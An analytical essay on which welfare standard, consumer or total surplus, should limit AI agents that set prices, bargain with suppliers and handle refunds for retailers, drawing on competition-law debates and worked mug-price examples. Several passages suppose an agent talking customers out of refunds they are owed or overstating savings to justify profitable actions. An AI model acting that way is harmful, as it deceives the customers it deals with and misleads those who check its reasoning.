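# Which welfare standard should constrain AI agents acting for commercial principals

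## The firm, its AI agent and the people they deal with

A welfare standard is a test for judging an act by how much better or worse off it leaves people. Competition lawyers and economists apply such tests to mergers, prices and contracts, and they have long disagreed about whether to count only consumers' gains and losses or everybody's. The disagreement now also matters for AI agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps toward a goal someone has given them. Firms have begun to give agents commercial goals, and the agents pursue them in dealings with people who had no part in choosing those goals.

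An online retailer of household goods might use one agent to set the price of each product, bargain with suppliers over the price of stock, and handle refund requests. The retailer is the agent's principal, the person or firm it acts for. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, uses "principal" in much the same way, and includes businesses whose service agents deal with consumers. Anyone else affected by the agent's actions is a third party.

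Customers have the most direct stake. They gain when the agent cuts a price to clear old stock, or takes a minute to settle a refund that would have taken a call centre a week. They lose when it raises a price, or talks them out of a refund the retailer owes them. Frequent repricing need not mean higher prices. The web data company Decodo tracked price changes in 2025 and found that about half of those in the US were decreases (cited in Durbin and D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*).

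The agent may give suppliers orders that no human buyer at the retailer had time to negotiate, or it may make them accept a worse price. The retailer's workers are also third parties, although they work inside the firm. An agent that handles refunds well could spare them dull calls or replace them. Rivals lose sales when the agent undercuts them and gain sales when it sets prices too high. Bystanders neither buy from the retailer nor sell to it, but if the agent offers everyone free returns, those who live along the retailer's delivery routes will have more vans passing their homes.

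### What firms already delegate

Each of the three jobs has a real counterpart. Westmoreland (2026), in *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant*, announces workflows that change prices and restock goods for merchants on Amazon's marketplace. They run around the clock, even while the merchant is logged out, within limits the merchant sets. Wheatley (2026), in *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now*, describes agents on Amazon's customer-service platform that handle refunds. They verify the order, confirm that the wrong item arrived, provide a return address and issue the refund. They turn to a human if the refund exceeds the firm's pre-approved limit or the case needs human judgment.

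On the buying side, Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone use AI negotiators to reach binding deals with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* described an earlier Walmart chatbot that negotiated with 2,000 suppliers simultaneously, but only over smaller contracts for equipment the company uses, not the goods it sells. A case study from Thunderbird, a management school at Arizona State University, credits the Walmart and Maersk pilots with cost savings but also reports trouble maintaining relationships with suppliers.

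It is hard to say how common any of this is. A product launch is evidence that a firm can buy such an agent, but very weak evidence of how many do. Durbin and D'Innocenzio say it is unclear how widely retailers use AI pricing. They cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy Simon-Kucher of more than 2,200 business leaders across 39 industries, in which 28% said they used AI software for "real-time price optimization". That category may include a lot of software much simpler than an agent.

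The limits in these products mostly serve the principal. A refund cap protects the retailer from an agent that is too generous, but it doesn't help a customer whose agent is too stingy. The retailer also can't foresee every case and write an instruction for it. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare this to writing a contract, which can never cover every contingency. One of their examples of a general instruction is to turn $100,000 into $1 million within months by selling on a retail platform. That instruction sets a target without specifying who the money should come from.

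### Surplus, transfers and deadweight loss

Economists measure what each party gains or loses by starting from willingness to pay, the most a buyer would give for one unit of a good. Suppose the retailer sells mugs that cost it 2 each. Demand is Q = 10 − P, where P is the price and Q is the number of mugs in thousands, enough for a smooth line to represent many separate buyers fairly. At a price of 10, nobody buys. Each price cut of 1 adds demand for another thousand mugs, from people who value a mug a little less than the previous buyers do. The demand line therefore shows what buyers would pay, in descending order from 10.

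Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid for what they bought, minus what they did pay. At a price of 2, buyers purchase 8 units, for which they would have paid between 2 and 10 each, or 6 on average and 48 in total. They pay 16, so consumer surplus is 32. Producer surplus is what sellers receive minus what production costs them. The retailer in this example has no fixed costs such as rent, so its producer surplus equals its profit, which is 0 when the price equals cost. Total surplus is the sum of the two, 32.

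If the agent raises the price to 6, buyers take 4 units, which they value at an average of 8 each, or 32 in total. They pay 24, so their surplus falls to 8. The retailer earns 4 on each unit, for a profit of 16. No other price would be more profitable (at 5 or 7 the profit is 15), so an agent with no rival and instructed only to maximise profit would choose 6.

| | Price 2 | Price 6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
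| Units sold | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| Consumer surplus | 32 | 8 | −24 |
| Profit | 0 | 16 | +16 |
| Total surplus | 32 | 24 | −8 |

Consumers lose 24 and the retailer gains only 16. The retailer's gain comes from the buyers of 4 units, who keep buying and pay 4 more for each. Economists call this a transfer, because one party's gain equals another's loss and total surplus is unchanged. The other 4 units go unsold. Their would-be buyers valued them at between 2 and 6, or 4 on average, so at the old price of 2 they had an average surplus of 2 per unit. Their total loss of 8 is a deadweight loss, which is surplus that nobody receives because worthwhile sales do not take place. Kaplow (2011), in *On the Choice of Welfare Standards in Competition Law*, states the general rule that the surplus consumers lose equals the deadweight loss plus the transfer, where the transfer is the quantity still sold times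 the rise in price. Here that gives 24 = 8 + (4 × 4).

The agent's other two jobs can be described in the same terms. A refund is a transfer from the retailer to a customer, apart from the time they both spend on it. A discount that the agent gets from a supplier is also a transfer, provided the supplier still delivers the same goods in the same quantity.

But bargaining can also destroy surplus. Hadfield and Koh point out that a principal often does better by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal, and that a designer can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than an employer can choose a person's. If the retailer and the supplier both send agents built to hold out, some deals that would have been profitable for both firms will fail. Hadfield and Koh warn of this race to the bottom but don't estimate how likely it is.

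The table covers only the people who buy mugs and the firm that sells them. A fuller count would add the profits of the supplier and rival firms, and would need some way to put a monetary value on a lost job or a noisy street. A calculation that looks complete can therefore leave out much of what the agent does to third parties.

### Pareto improvements and the Kaldor-Hicks test

A change is a Pareto improvement if someone gains by it and nobody loses. At a price of 6, a buyer who would pay 5 goes without a mug that costs the retailer 2. If the retailer sold that one buyer a mug for 4 and left everyone else's price alone, the buyer would gain 1, the retailer would gain 2, and nobody would lose. Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient when no such change remains. In the example, the outcome at a price of 2 is efficient because everyone who would pay more than a mug costs already has one.

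Hadfield and Koh use the idealised competitive market as their benchmark, because Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that its equilibrium is Pareto efficient. They expect AI shopping agents to move real markets closer to that benchmark by making it easier to compare prices, and expect agents that misread their owners' wishes to move markets further from it.

Cutting the price for everybody from 6 to 2 gains consumers 24 but loses the retailer 16, so it is not a Pareto improvement. It does pass the looser Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes this test if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they pay the compensation. Here, consumers could give the retailer 16 and keep 8. Raising the price from 2 to 6 fails the test because the retailer's gain of 16 would not cover the consumers' loss of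 24.

Total surplus tracks the Kaldor-Hicks test, rising exactly when the gains, measured in money, exceed the losses. It can rise even when many people end up poorer. The change would be part of a Pareto improvement only if the winners actually compensated the losers.

A rule that a commercial agent must never make anyone worse off would come close to banning competition, since a retailer that undercuts a rival by even a penny takes sales from it. The Kaldor-Hicks test is too permissive. Under it, an agent could take 9 from a customer to gain 10 for the retailer, and nobody would have to compensate the customer.

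### A goal, a limit or a test in court

People who argue about welfare standards sometimes have different uses in mind, and a good argument for one use may be a poor one for another.

A welfare standard can be a goal to maximise. Kaplow discusses consumer and total welfare as goals for competition law, and a legislature can adopt either while every firm under its laws continues to seek profit. But it is hard to imagine a retailer paying for an agent that pursued either goal. An agent that maximised total surplus would price the mug at its cost of 2 and earn the retailer nothing. One that maximised consumer surplus would price it below cost, because each further cut helps buyers and the retailer's losses aren't counted.

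A standard can instead limit how an agent pursues another goal. The agent then seeks profit but rejects any option that fails the standard, and it may choose freely among the rest. An act fails the consumer welfare standard if it lowers consumer surplus, and it fails the total welfare standard if it lowers total surplus, regardless of who gains or loses.

A limit on acts that lower welfare needs a baseline, the situation with which an act's effects are compared. Suppose the mug already sells at 6 and the agent keeps that price. Consumers have lost nothing compared with yesterday, but they are 24 worse off than at a price of 2 and 8 better off than with no sale at all. Of these three baselines, only the price of 2 would lead the consumer welfare standard to forbid the price of 6.

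A court can use a standard to judge what a firm has already done. Judges hear both sides, work from evidence about actual prices and sales, can take months, and see only the disputes that someone brings. An agent under a limit has to predict the effect of each price before posting it, using whatever data the retailer holds, perhaps thousands of times a day. A standard that suits a court could therefore be unworkable inside an agent. Kaplow mentions, without pursuing the point, that one standard may be easier to apply than the other or may serve as a practical proxy for it. Someone who ultimately cares about total surplus could therefore still want consumer surplus as the agent's limit.

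Retailers deploy agents to make money, so the practical question is which standard, if any, should limit what the agent does for the firm. Making agents more faithful to their principals will not answer it. Shahidi and colleagues see the core problem in designing an agent as eliciting the principal's preferences and ensuring that the agent honours them. The retailer's agent could do both perfectly and still leave customers 24 worse off to make the retailer 16 better off, because the retailer wants that gain.

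Perhaps the agent needs no limit beyond the law that already binds the retailer, since a human pricing manager would also have picked 6. If it does need one, somebody has to choose between the two standards. The rise from 2 to 6 gives no reason to prefer either, because it lowers both consumer surplus and total surplus.

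## Where the consumer and total welfare standards disagree

If ΔC is the change in consumer surplus and ΔF is the change in the firm's profit, the consumer welfare standard requires ΔC ≥ 0 and the total welfare standard requires ΔC + ΔF ≥ 0. Raising the mug price from 2 to 6 fails both. The standards give different results when an act reduces consumer surplus but raises the firm's profit by at least as much. For example, an act that costs consumers 24 and gains the retailer 30 passes the total welfare standard but fails the consumer welfare standard.

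An act can also raise consumer surplus while lowering total surplus. If the retailer charges 1 for mugs that cost it 2, customers buy 9 and consumer surplus rises from 32 to 40.5. The retailer loses 9, so total surplus falls to 31.5. Firms seldom want to sell at a loss for long, and nearly all the debate has been about acts that benefit the firm and harm its customers.

The simplest example is a pure transfer. If the retailer owes a customer a refund of 20 and its agent talks the customer out of it, the agent passes the total welfare standard but fails the consumer welfare standard. Competition authorities rarely rule on cases this simple, but a refund agent could face them many times a day.

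### Williamson's trade-off

Most of the dispute has been about mergers, which can cut a firm's costs and weaken its competition at the same time. The economist Oliver Williamson modelled that combination in 1968. Heyer (2006), in *Welfare Standards and Merger Analysis*, starts from Williamson's model in arguing for the total welfare standard. (Heyer was then economics director of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, but was giving a personal view.)

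Suppose the mug retailer merges with a competitor. Before the merger, each firm pays 2 for a mug, and competition keeps the retail price at 2. After the merger, sharing a warehouse cuts the cost per mug to 1, but the retail price rises to 3 because the merged firm has one fewer rival.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit cost | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Price | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Units sold | 8 | 7 | −1 |
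| Consumer surplus | 32 | 24.5 | −7.5 |
| Profit | 0 | 14 | +14 |
| Total surplus | 32 | 38.5 | +6.5 |

Consumers lose 7.5, of which 7 is a transfer to the merged firm and 0.5 is deadweight loss. The firm also saves 7 on costs. Total surplus therefore rises by 6.5, the cost saving minus the deadweight loss, so the merger passes the total welfare standard but fails the consumer welfare standard.

The savings far exceed the deadweight loss because the firm saves money on every mug it still sells, while the loss comes only from the mugs it stops selling. A saving of about 0.07 per mug, less than 4% of the original cost, would have been enough to offset the deadweight loss from a 50% price rise. In Williamson's own illustrations, small savings also offset large price rises, and Heyer reports that much of the later criticism concerned the assumptions behind them.

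Hovenkamp (2017), in *Antitrust Policy and Inequality of Wealth*, gives the example of a merger that raises prices and costs consumers $100 million but saves the merging firms $120 million, none of which they pass on. Total surplus rises by at least $20 million, and by more if some of the consumers' loss is a transfer to the firms. The merger still fails the consumer welfare standard, and Hovenkamp, who defends that standard, would block it.

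An agent could face the same conflict on a small scale. For example, it might be able to switch the retailer's deliveries to a slower carrier, which would save the retailer 12 but leave customers worse off by 10 because they would wait longer.

Hovenkamp doubts that courts often face this conflict. He writes that in 125 years of litigation, no American court had identified a merger or other practice that reduced output, harmed consumers and produced savings large enough to justify it. The largest savings usually come from economies of scale, which a firm achieves by selling more. Heyer's main example, however, requires no extra sales. If one of two merging firms has a half-empty factory, that factory can take over the other firm's production, which frees the other firm's plant for another use. This benefits the economy but gives the merged firm no reason to cut its price.

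The shortage of court cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. Heyer points out that firms have little reason to document a saving they expect the authorities to ignore. And courts are unlikely to review an agent's choice of carrier, so the conflict could be common for agents even if it is rarely litigated.

### Two meanings of "consumer welfare"

The term "consumer welfare" became confusing in the 1970s. Robert Bork, a law professor and later a judge, argued in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) that competition law should promote "consumer welfare", by which he meant total surplus. A year later the Supreme Court described the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, as a "consumer welfare prescription".

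According to Kaplow, writers have since used "consumer welfare" inconsistently. Some mean the welfare of consumers, some follow Bork, and others don't say which welfare standard they mean. The Antitrust Modernization Commission, a US body that reported in 2007, wrote that the law prohibits anticompetitive conduct that harms consumer welfare, then explained in a footnote that it was not choosing a definition. Kaplow suspects that the phrase remains in use partly because it appeals to outsiders more than "total welfare" does. An instruction to an AI agent to "protect consumer welfare" would be ambiguous.

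Most competition authorities say they apply the consumer welfare standard in its literal sense. *The Consumer Welfare Standard* (2023), an OECD background note, describes it as the predominant standard in many jurisdictions for at least a few decades. The note counts quality, range and innovation as part of consumer welfare, as well as price. Under the 2010 US merger guidelines, officials were to consider whether a merger's savings would be enough to reverse its potential harm to consumers. US agencies issued new guidelines in 2023. The OECD note also records a growing complaint that the consumer welfare standard is too narrow.

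The European Union's 2004 guidelines required that consumers "not be worse off as a result of the merger". In December 2026 the European Commission announced revised rules that take more account of innovation and investment. The Commission said it would still block deals that concentrate power at consumers' expense, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eases merger rules to enhance businesses' ability to compete* (2026).

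Canada came closest to applying the total welfare standard. Its law long permitted a merger that harmed competition if the savings exceeded and offset the harm. The best-known example is Superior Propane's purchase of a rival, ICG Propane. Canada's Competition Tribunal expected prices to rise, but it put the deadweight loss at about 3 million Canadian dollars a year and the savings at about 29.2 million, so it let the merger stand. On appeal, a court told the Tribunal to consider the effect on poorer customers as well, and the Tribunal reached the same result. Parliament repealed this defence in December 2023. New Zealand's competition authority can still authorise a merger for its public benefits even if consumers receive none of them, according to the OECD note.

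### Why the existing price matters

Even when an act fails both standards, they can disagree about how serious the failure is. Kaplow shows that the size of the harm depends on how far the price already exceeds cost, and that the two measures of harm move in opposite directions. With the unit cost back at 2, these are the losses from raising the mug price by 1:

| Price rise | Loss of consumer surplus | Loss of total surplus |
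|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 to 5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 to 7 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

When the price is near cost, many people buy mugs and nearly all of them pay the increase, so consumers lose a lot. Total surplus falls very little, because the few who stop buying valued a mug at barely more than it cost to supply. When the price is already 6, fewer people are left to pay the increase, so consumers lose less. But the people who now stop buying would have paid between 6 and 7 for a mug that costs 2 to supply, so each lost sale reduces total surplus by between 4 and 5.

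A strict limit would forbid all three rises under either standard. The standards differ when the limit tolerates some harm, as it probably must, since the agent can only estimate harm. Suppose the retailer makes its agent ask a manager before any price change with a predicted harm of more than 4. If the agent measures harm by consumer surplus, it must ask before raising the price from 2 to 3, where the good sells near cost, but not from 6 to 7, where the margin is already large. If it measures harm by total surplus, the reverse is true.

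An agent with no rivals would raise the price from 6 to 7 only by mistake, since 6 is its most profitable price. Raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 1 to the retailer's profit and reduces total surplus by 3.5. The tolerance would also have to apply to the sum of recent changes, since an agent could otherwise raise the price from 2 to 6 in forty small steps without ever asking.

Kaplow noticed that antitrust authorities don't act as their professed consumer welfare standard implies. Merger guidelines call for the toughest scrutiny in concentrated markets, where prices are probably already high. That makes sense under a total welfare standard, but a given price rise harms consumers most where the market was competitive. Officials could reply that mergers raise prices more in concentrated markets. Kaplow answers that the difference would have to be large enough to make consumers' losses greater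 there, and that in one simple model of oligopoly there is no difference.

The starting price also affects Williamson's trade-off. The mug merger needed a saving of only 0.07 per mug because the price began at cost. If the price had gone from 4 to 5, the merger would have needed a saving of 0.5 per mug, seven times as much. Williamson accepted that prices often exceed cost before a merger but concluded, according to Heyer, that adjusting for this made no material difference. The adjustment may have mattered in the propane case. *The Economics of Welfare Standards in Antitrust* (Farrell and Katz, 2006) cites the economists Thomas Ross and Ralph Winter, who argued that the calculation greatly understated the deadweight loss because it assumed a starting price equal to marginal cost, the cost of one more unit.

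### Ease of application and the wording of the law

Hovenkamp defends the consumer welfare standard on the ground that courts can apply it, rather than with the better-known argument that owners are on average richer than consumers. A court reviewing a merger under this standard has to determine whether output or quality has fallen, but not by how much. Under the total welfare standard, it has to estimate how many sales were lost, what they were worth to buyers and how much the firm saves on each unit. If the merger also improved the product, the court must put a value on that too. Hovenkamp thinks doing all this in a moderately close case would be "heroic".

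Heyer replies that even predicting whether a merger will raise the price is hard. Lower costs push the price down and weaker competition pushes it up, so officials need to know the shape of demand and how the remaining firms will compete. They also have to separate savings on each extra unit, which tend to lower the price, from savings in fixed costs, which generally don't. Heyer saw merging firms and officials spend a great deal on that distinction, which matters far less under the total welfare standard. Officials also don't need an exact total under that standard when the savings clearly exceed any plausible deadweight loss, as in the mug merger, where the savings were 7 and the deadweight loss was 0.5.

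Heyer's reply is much weaker for an agent that sets prices, because the agent chooses the future price that a merger authority would have to predict. If the agent raises the price of an unchanged product, it can know that buyers will be worse off without estimating demand. If the unit cost falls at the same time, the agent needs to estimate how many buyers will leave to apply the total welfare standard. The consumer welfare standard loses this advantage when quality changes too. With the slower carrier, the agent has to estimate how much waiting harms customers under either standard.

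The wording of the law is less helpful. The Clayton Act prohibits US mergers that may substantially lessen competition and, as Heyer stresses, doesn't mention consumers. Hovenkamp thinks the legislators who passed the Sherman Act in 1890 worried mostly about high prices and the fate of small firms. He calls this weak support for the consumer welfare standard, but says the support for total welfare is weaker still. Heyer takes no side on what the legislators intended, but says that if the history does rule out the total welfare standard, new legislation should correct the error.

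Farrell and Katz point out that US antitrust law prohibits harm to consumers or to efficiency only when a firm causes it through anticompetitive conduct. A firm that has acquired a monopoly lawfully may charge a monopoly price, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2004. If the mug retailer had no rivals, its agent could raise the price from 2 to 6 without breaking antitrust law, even though the increase fails both standards. A limit based only on a welfare standard would therefore restrict the agent more than antitrust law restricts the retailer.

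### Society's objective and an enforcer's rule

Heyer's basic argument for total welfare is that the people who make things count as much as the people who buy them, and that ignoring profit means accepting less total welfare. Farrell and Katz accept total surplus as the ultimate goal of competition policy but deny that every official should therefore apply it case by case. A defence lawyer argues for one side even though the purpose of a trial is justice, and an official might likewise serve total surplus best by considering only consumers.

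One reason is that firms know their own savings better than officials do, and they will claim large savings if a merger's approval depends on them. Farrell and Katz consider making the firms compensate consumers for their loss. The merged mug seller would gain 14, pay 7.5 and keep 6.5, which is the rise in total surplus. If the savings were imaginary and the unit cost stayed at 2, the seller would gain only 7 from the higher price and would call off the merger rather than pay 7.5, so nobody would have to audit the claim. Farrell and Katz want the payment as proof of the savings, but they concede that paying millions of consumers is expensive. A promise not to raise the price could serve the same purpose.

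The same problem could arise inside an agent. If a developer trains it for profit and lets it estimate the savings that justify its actions, each overestimate may permit another profitable action.

Firms also choose which mergers to propose. Farrell and Katz describe a model by the economist Bruce Lyons in which a firm picks the most profitable merger that the authority will allow. Suppose the mug retailer can merge with a distant firm or with its closest rival, but not both. Either merger cuts unit cost to 1. The distant merger leaves the price at 2, for a profit of 8 and a total surplus of 40. The merger with the rival raises the price to 3, for a profit of 14 and a total surplus of 38.5. Both pass the total welfare standard, so the retailer picks the rival. The consumer welfare standard blocks that merger because it raises the price, so the retailer merges with the distant firm instead,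 and total surplus is higher.

With different numbers, the total welfare standard can just as easily be the better one. If the distant merger cut cost only to 1.9, total surplus would be 32.8, and blocking the merger with the rival would be a bad mistake. Farrell and Katz say that we can't tell from such models which situation is more common.

The first may be more common for pricing agents. A merger with a close rival ties the cost saving to the loss of competition, so the authority has to accept both or neither. An agent that finds a cheaper supplier can take the saving without changing the price. Even with the slower carrier, where the saving does come with harm to customers, the agent could cut prices enough to make up the 10 they lose and still leave the retailer 2 better off.

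Farrell and Katz's last reason is that firms lobby officials, while consumers, who each have little at stake, mostly don't. In a model by the economists Damien Neven and Lars-Hendrik Röller, an agency gives weight both to its official standard and to what firms would spend to influence it. If the weights are equal, lobbying makes an agency told to protect consumers count profits as well, so it ends up maximising total surplus, while an agency told to protect total surplus counts profits twice.

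By the same arithmetic, an agent trained to maximise profit plus consumer surplus, which is total surplus, would sell mugs at their cost of 2. An agent trained to maximise profit plus total surplus would charge about 4.67. Although the second objective includes everyone's welfare, it favours the firm because it counts profit twice.

In the same model, total surplus is the better standard for the agency if lobbying has no influence, because an agency that looked only at consumers would block some worthwhile mergers. Farrell and Katz concluded that the case for total surplus as an enforcer's rule was much weaker than most economists had understood, but they weren't ready to give it up. Their doubt was partly about how much firms' interests already influence officials. That concern is relevant to a retailer's AI agent, because it works for the retailer from the start.

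## The distributional argument for favouring consumers

An agent that talks a customer out of a refund of 20 leaves total surplus unchanged, so it fails only the consumer welfare standard. The usual defence of that result is that the owners of firms are on average richer than their customers, and that an extra unit of money does more good for a poorer person. If both premises are true, customers lose more wellbeing from a transfer to owners than the owners gain.

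Pittman (2007), in *Consumer Surplus as the Appropriate Standard for Antitrust Enforcement*, makes this argument in reply to Heyer and other defenders of total welfare. The transfer in a merger is often much larger than the deadweight loss, so how it is treated matters a lot. Pittman had studied a merger proposed in the 1980s between two US railways, the Santa Fe and the Southern Pacific, and estimated that the transfer from shippers to the merged railway would be two to five times the direct welfare loss. Williamson preferred to leave distribution to taxes and public spending, but recognised that giving it even a slight weight could change the result.

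### Who owns firms and who buys from them

Pittman cites a 2004 Federal Reserve survey in which the richest 1% of US families held slightly more than a third of all net worth, while the poorer half held 2.5%. Wealth is still very concentrated. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) reports that the top 1% held 31.7% in the third quarter of 2025, nearly as much as the bottom 90% combined. The 2004 and 2025 figures come from different data sets, so they don't show that concentration has fallen.

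Share ownership matters more here than total wealth, because shareholders receive the profits of large firms. The poorer half of US households held only 1.1% of corporate equities and mutual fund shares in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). Beren (2026) reports in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* that 56% of families owned stock in 2025, including through funds and retirement accounts, but only 19% owned shares directly. Among direct owners, the median holding was $30,000 and the mean was $524,300, because a few portfolios are very large.

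Spending is unequal too. The top tenth of earners accounted for nearly half of US consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, according to an analysis by the economist Mark Zandi that CBS News reported. Suppose firms throughout the economy raised prices, took an extra $100 from consumers in proportion to their spending, and paid it all to shareholders. The top tenth of earners would pay nearly $50 of it. The poorer half of households would surely pay much more than the $1 or so they got back through their shares. The first premise is therefore true on average, although the poor wouldn't pay most of the increase. Kaplow makes the same point about price cuts, which benefit richer people more in absolute terms because they buy more.

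Pensions make ownership somewhat less unequal. The richest 1% hold only about 12% of the money in defined contribution plans, where a saver's pension depends on how the investments perform. That figure combines two Federal Reserve series, *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* (2026) and *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026). Owners also don't receive all the gain from a higher price. Kaplow notes that managers and workers, especially unionized workers, may capture part of it, and that the government taxes some of what remains.

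The averages can be badly wrong for a particular product. Farrell and Katz give the example of a merger between makers of expensive fountain pens, whose customers may well be richer than the people who make the pens. They ask why a policy meant to help the poor would count rich and poor consumers alike. A consumer standard would also count a person's gains as a buyer while ignoring the same person's gains as a worker or shareholder.

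Pittman replies that officials needn't trace who gains and loses in every market. The law bans price-fixing outright, even though a few cartels might do some good, because examining each one would cost more than it was worth. Officials could likewise treat every transfer from customers to owners as one from poorer to richer people, and accept that this will be wrong in some markets, such as the one for fountain pens.

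That assumption is harder to make when the customer is another firm. Farrell and Katz know of no evidence that shareholders' wealth varies systematically with a firm's place in the supply chain. Pittman answers that firms pass part of a cost increase on to their own customers, and cites a review that put the share at roughly 30% to 70%. If the mug retailer's agent added 100 to the bills of the cafés it supplies, people buying coffee would eventually pay roughly 30 to 70 of it.

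Pittman expects the share to be near the top of that range because competing buyers usually face the same increase. But an agent that bargains with each café separately might get a higher price only from the weakest negotiator. That café couldn't raise its own prices much without losing customers, so its owner would bear most of the cost. Kaplow points out that the owner of a very small firm may have a roughly average income, and such an owner could easily be poorer than the retailer's shareholders.

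### How much should profit count?

The ownership figures support giving profit less weight than consumer surplus, but the consumer welfare standard gives profit no weight. Heyer thinks anyone who wants to ignore profit should have to justify doing so.

Kaplow imagines a merger in which consumers lose 1 and producers gain 10, perhaps because the firms save on fixed costs and would not pass the savings on. Even if most of the 10 went to the rich, people on low and middle incomes might receive enough to offset their share of the loss. A standard that ignores profit would block this merger and could leave those people worse off.

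This is less clear for the poorer half of households, which own 1.1% of shares and so would receive only about 0.11 of the 10 directly. If they bore more than 11% of the consumers' loss of 1, they would lose more than they received. They would then be better off overall only if they gained enough in some other way, such as through pensions, wages or public spending. A 20% tax on the extra profit would raise 2, twice the consumers' loss, but the government would have to spend enough of it on these households to cover the difference.

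A welfare weight is how much one unit of gain to a given group counts in a sum of gains and losses. If consumer surplus has a weight of 1 and profit has a weight of w, the change in weighted welfare is

ΔW = ΔC + wΔF

where ΔC and ΔF are again the changes in consumer surplus and profit. Setting w to 1 gives the total welfare standard, and setting it to 0 gives the consumer welfare standard. When consumers lose and the firm gains, the result flips at w = −ΔC/ΔF, which is the consumers' loss divided by the firm's gain. The act passes if w is higher than this and fails if it is lower.

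| Act | ΔC | ΔF | w at which the result flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplow's merger | −1 | +10 | 0.10 |
| Mug merger | −7.5 | +14 | 0.54 |
| Slower carrier | −10 | +12 | 0.83 |
| Refund of 20 withheld | −20 | +20 | 1.00 |
| Mug price raised from 2 to 6 | −24 | +16 | 1.50 |

Someone who values profit half as much as consumer surplus would allow Kaplow's merger and narrowly reject the mug merger. Anyone who values profit even 1% less than consumer surplus would reject withholding the refund.

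The right weight depends partly on who receives each kind of surplus and partly on how much more a unit of money is worth to a poorer person. Alfred Marshall, the economist who introduced consumer surplus in 1890, thought that a pound gave an ordinary poor man much more satisfaction than it gave an ordinary rich one. Few people would disagree, but purchases don't reveal how large the difference is. Pittman concedes that the argument will not persuade readers who don't think moving a dollar from the rich to the poor generally improves welfare.

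An example with invented shares shows how the two parts combine. Suppose the poorer half of the population receives 30 of every 100 units of consumer surplus but only 5 of every 100 units of profit, including what reaches them through pensions and taxes. Let a unit of money for someone in the richer half count for r, where a unit for someone in the poorer half counts for 1. Then 100 units of consumer surplus are worth 30 + 70r, and 100 units of profit are worth 5 + 95r, so

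w = (5 + 95r) / (30 + 70r)

If r is a half, w is about 0.81, and if r is a quarter, w is about 0.61. If r is 0, so that gains to the richer half count for nothing, w is about 0.17, still high enough to allow Kaplow's merger. The mug merger fails only if r is below about 0.19. These results are sensitive to the invented shares. If the poorer half received only 2 of every 100 units of profit, w would fall to about 0.07 at r = 0, and Kaplow's merger would fail too.

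Ross and Winter, the economists who criticised the propane calculation, avoided choosing an exact weight by working out the weight at which a decision would change and asking whether that weight seemed reasonable. Pittman says this had some success in Canada but still leaves officials with discretion, which makes their decisions harder to predict. Ross and Winter also tried to infer a weight from Canada's other policies. They concluded that the government favoured redistribution only to the very poorest, which implied a weight on profit close to 1. Pittman knew of no comparable study for the United States.

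Another reason to count profit for less has nothing to do with wealth. Farrell and Katz mention evidence that managers of large companies spend some of the company's spare cash on their own interests, often inefficiently, so a unit of profit may produce less than a unit of benefit. They don't put much weight on this because the prospect of profit also encourages useful investment.

### Leaving redistribution to taxes

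Kaplow accepts that giving profit less weight would redistribute some income towards poorer people, but he still thinks it is a mistake. The economist Steven Shavell published the main argument for this view in 1981, and he and Kaplow developed it in a 1994 paper.

According to this argument, governments don't redistribute much more through taxes because doing so would lead some people to work less. Taxes that rise with income, and benefits that fall with it, reduce the reward for earning more. Competition law that helps poorer people has the same drawback, even though it doesn't tax anyone's wages. Richer people receive less from their investments and poorer people can buy more with what they earn, so being richer brings less of an advantage. People therefore have the same reason to work less as they would if taxes had redistributed the same amount. Kaplow compares the effect to raising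 a tax on profits and using the money to cut a tax on consumption.

Besides its effect on work, redistributing through competition law reduces total surplus every time it changes an outcome. A rule that favours consumers makes a difference only when it blocks something that would have raised total surplus, because the total welfare standard would already block everything else the rule blocks.

Kaplow compares a rule that leaves consumers with 12 and producers with 2 with one that leaves each with 10. If the government adopts the second rule and moves 5 from producers to consumers through taxes, consumers have 15 and producers have 5. Each side is 3 better off than under the first rule. A transfer can also leave both sides better off in the mug merger. Blocking the merger leaves consumers with 32 and the firms with no profit. If the government allows it and moves 10 of the profit of 14 to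 consumers, they have 34.5 and the merged firm keeps 4.

On this view, competition law should count everyone's gains equally and leave distribution to taxes and benefits. The government doesn't have to compensate people for each merger. Kaplow points out that when bad weather makes cocoa more expensive, nobody expects a tax cut for people who love chocolate. Taxes and benefits should depend on people's overall circumstances, whatever caused them.

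### If the taxes never come

In Kaplow's example, consumers end up with 15 only if the legislature transfers the 5. Otherwise they get 10, when they could have had 12. Pittman remarks that the principle of compensation "does not pay the rent". Glick, Lozada and Bush (2024), in *Antitrust's Normative Economic Theory Needs a Reboot*, find few historical examples of such compensation, and argue that increasing the power of wealthy corporations makes it even less likely. They also object to judging a policy by a payment that nobody makes. The same reasoning would justify stealing a car from a dealer if the thief would gladly have paid the dealer's price, since both would have gained from a sale.

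Kaplow has several replies to the political objection. Critics need some reason to think that the government redistributes too little rather than too much. It would also be odd for a legislature that wanted little redistribution to let one of its own agencies do more of it. And if the agency did help the poor, the legislature might offset that help when it next revised taxes and benefits, leaving the poor with about the same share of a smaller total.

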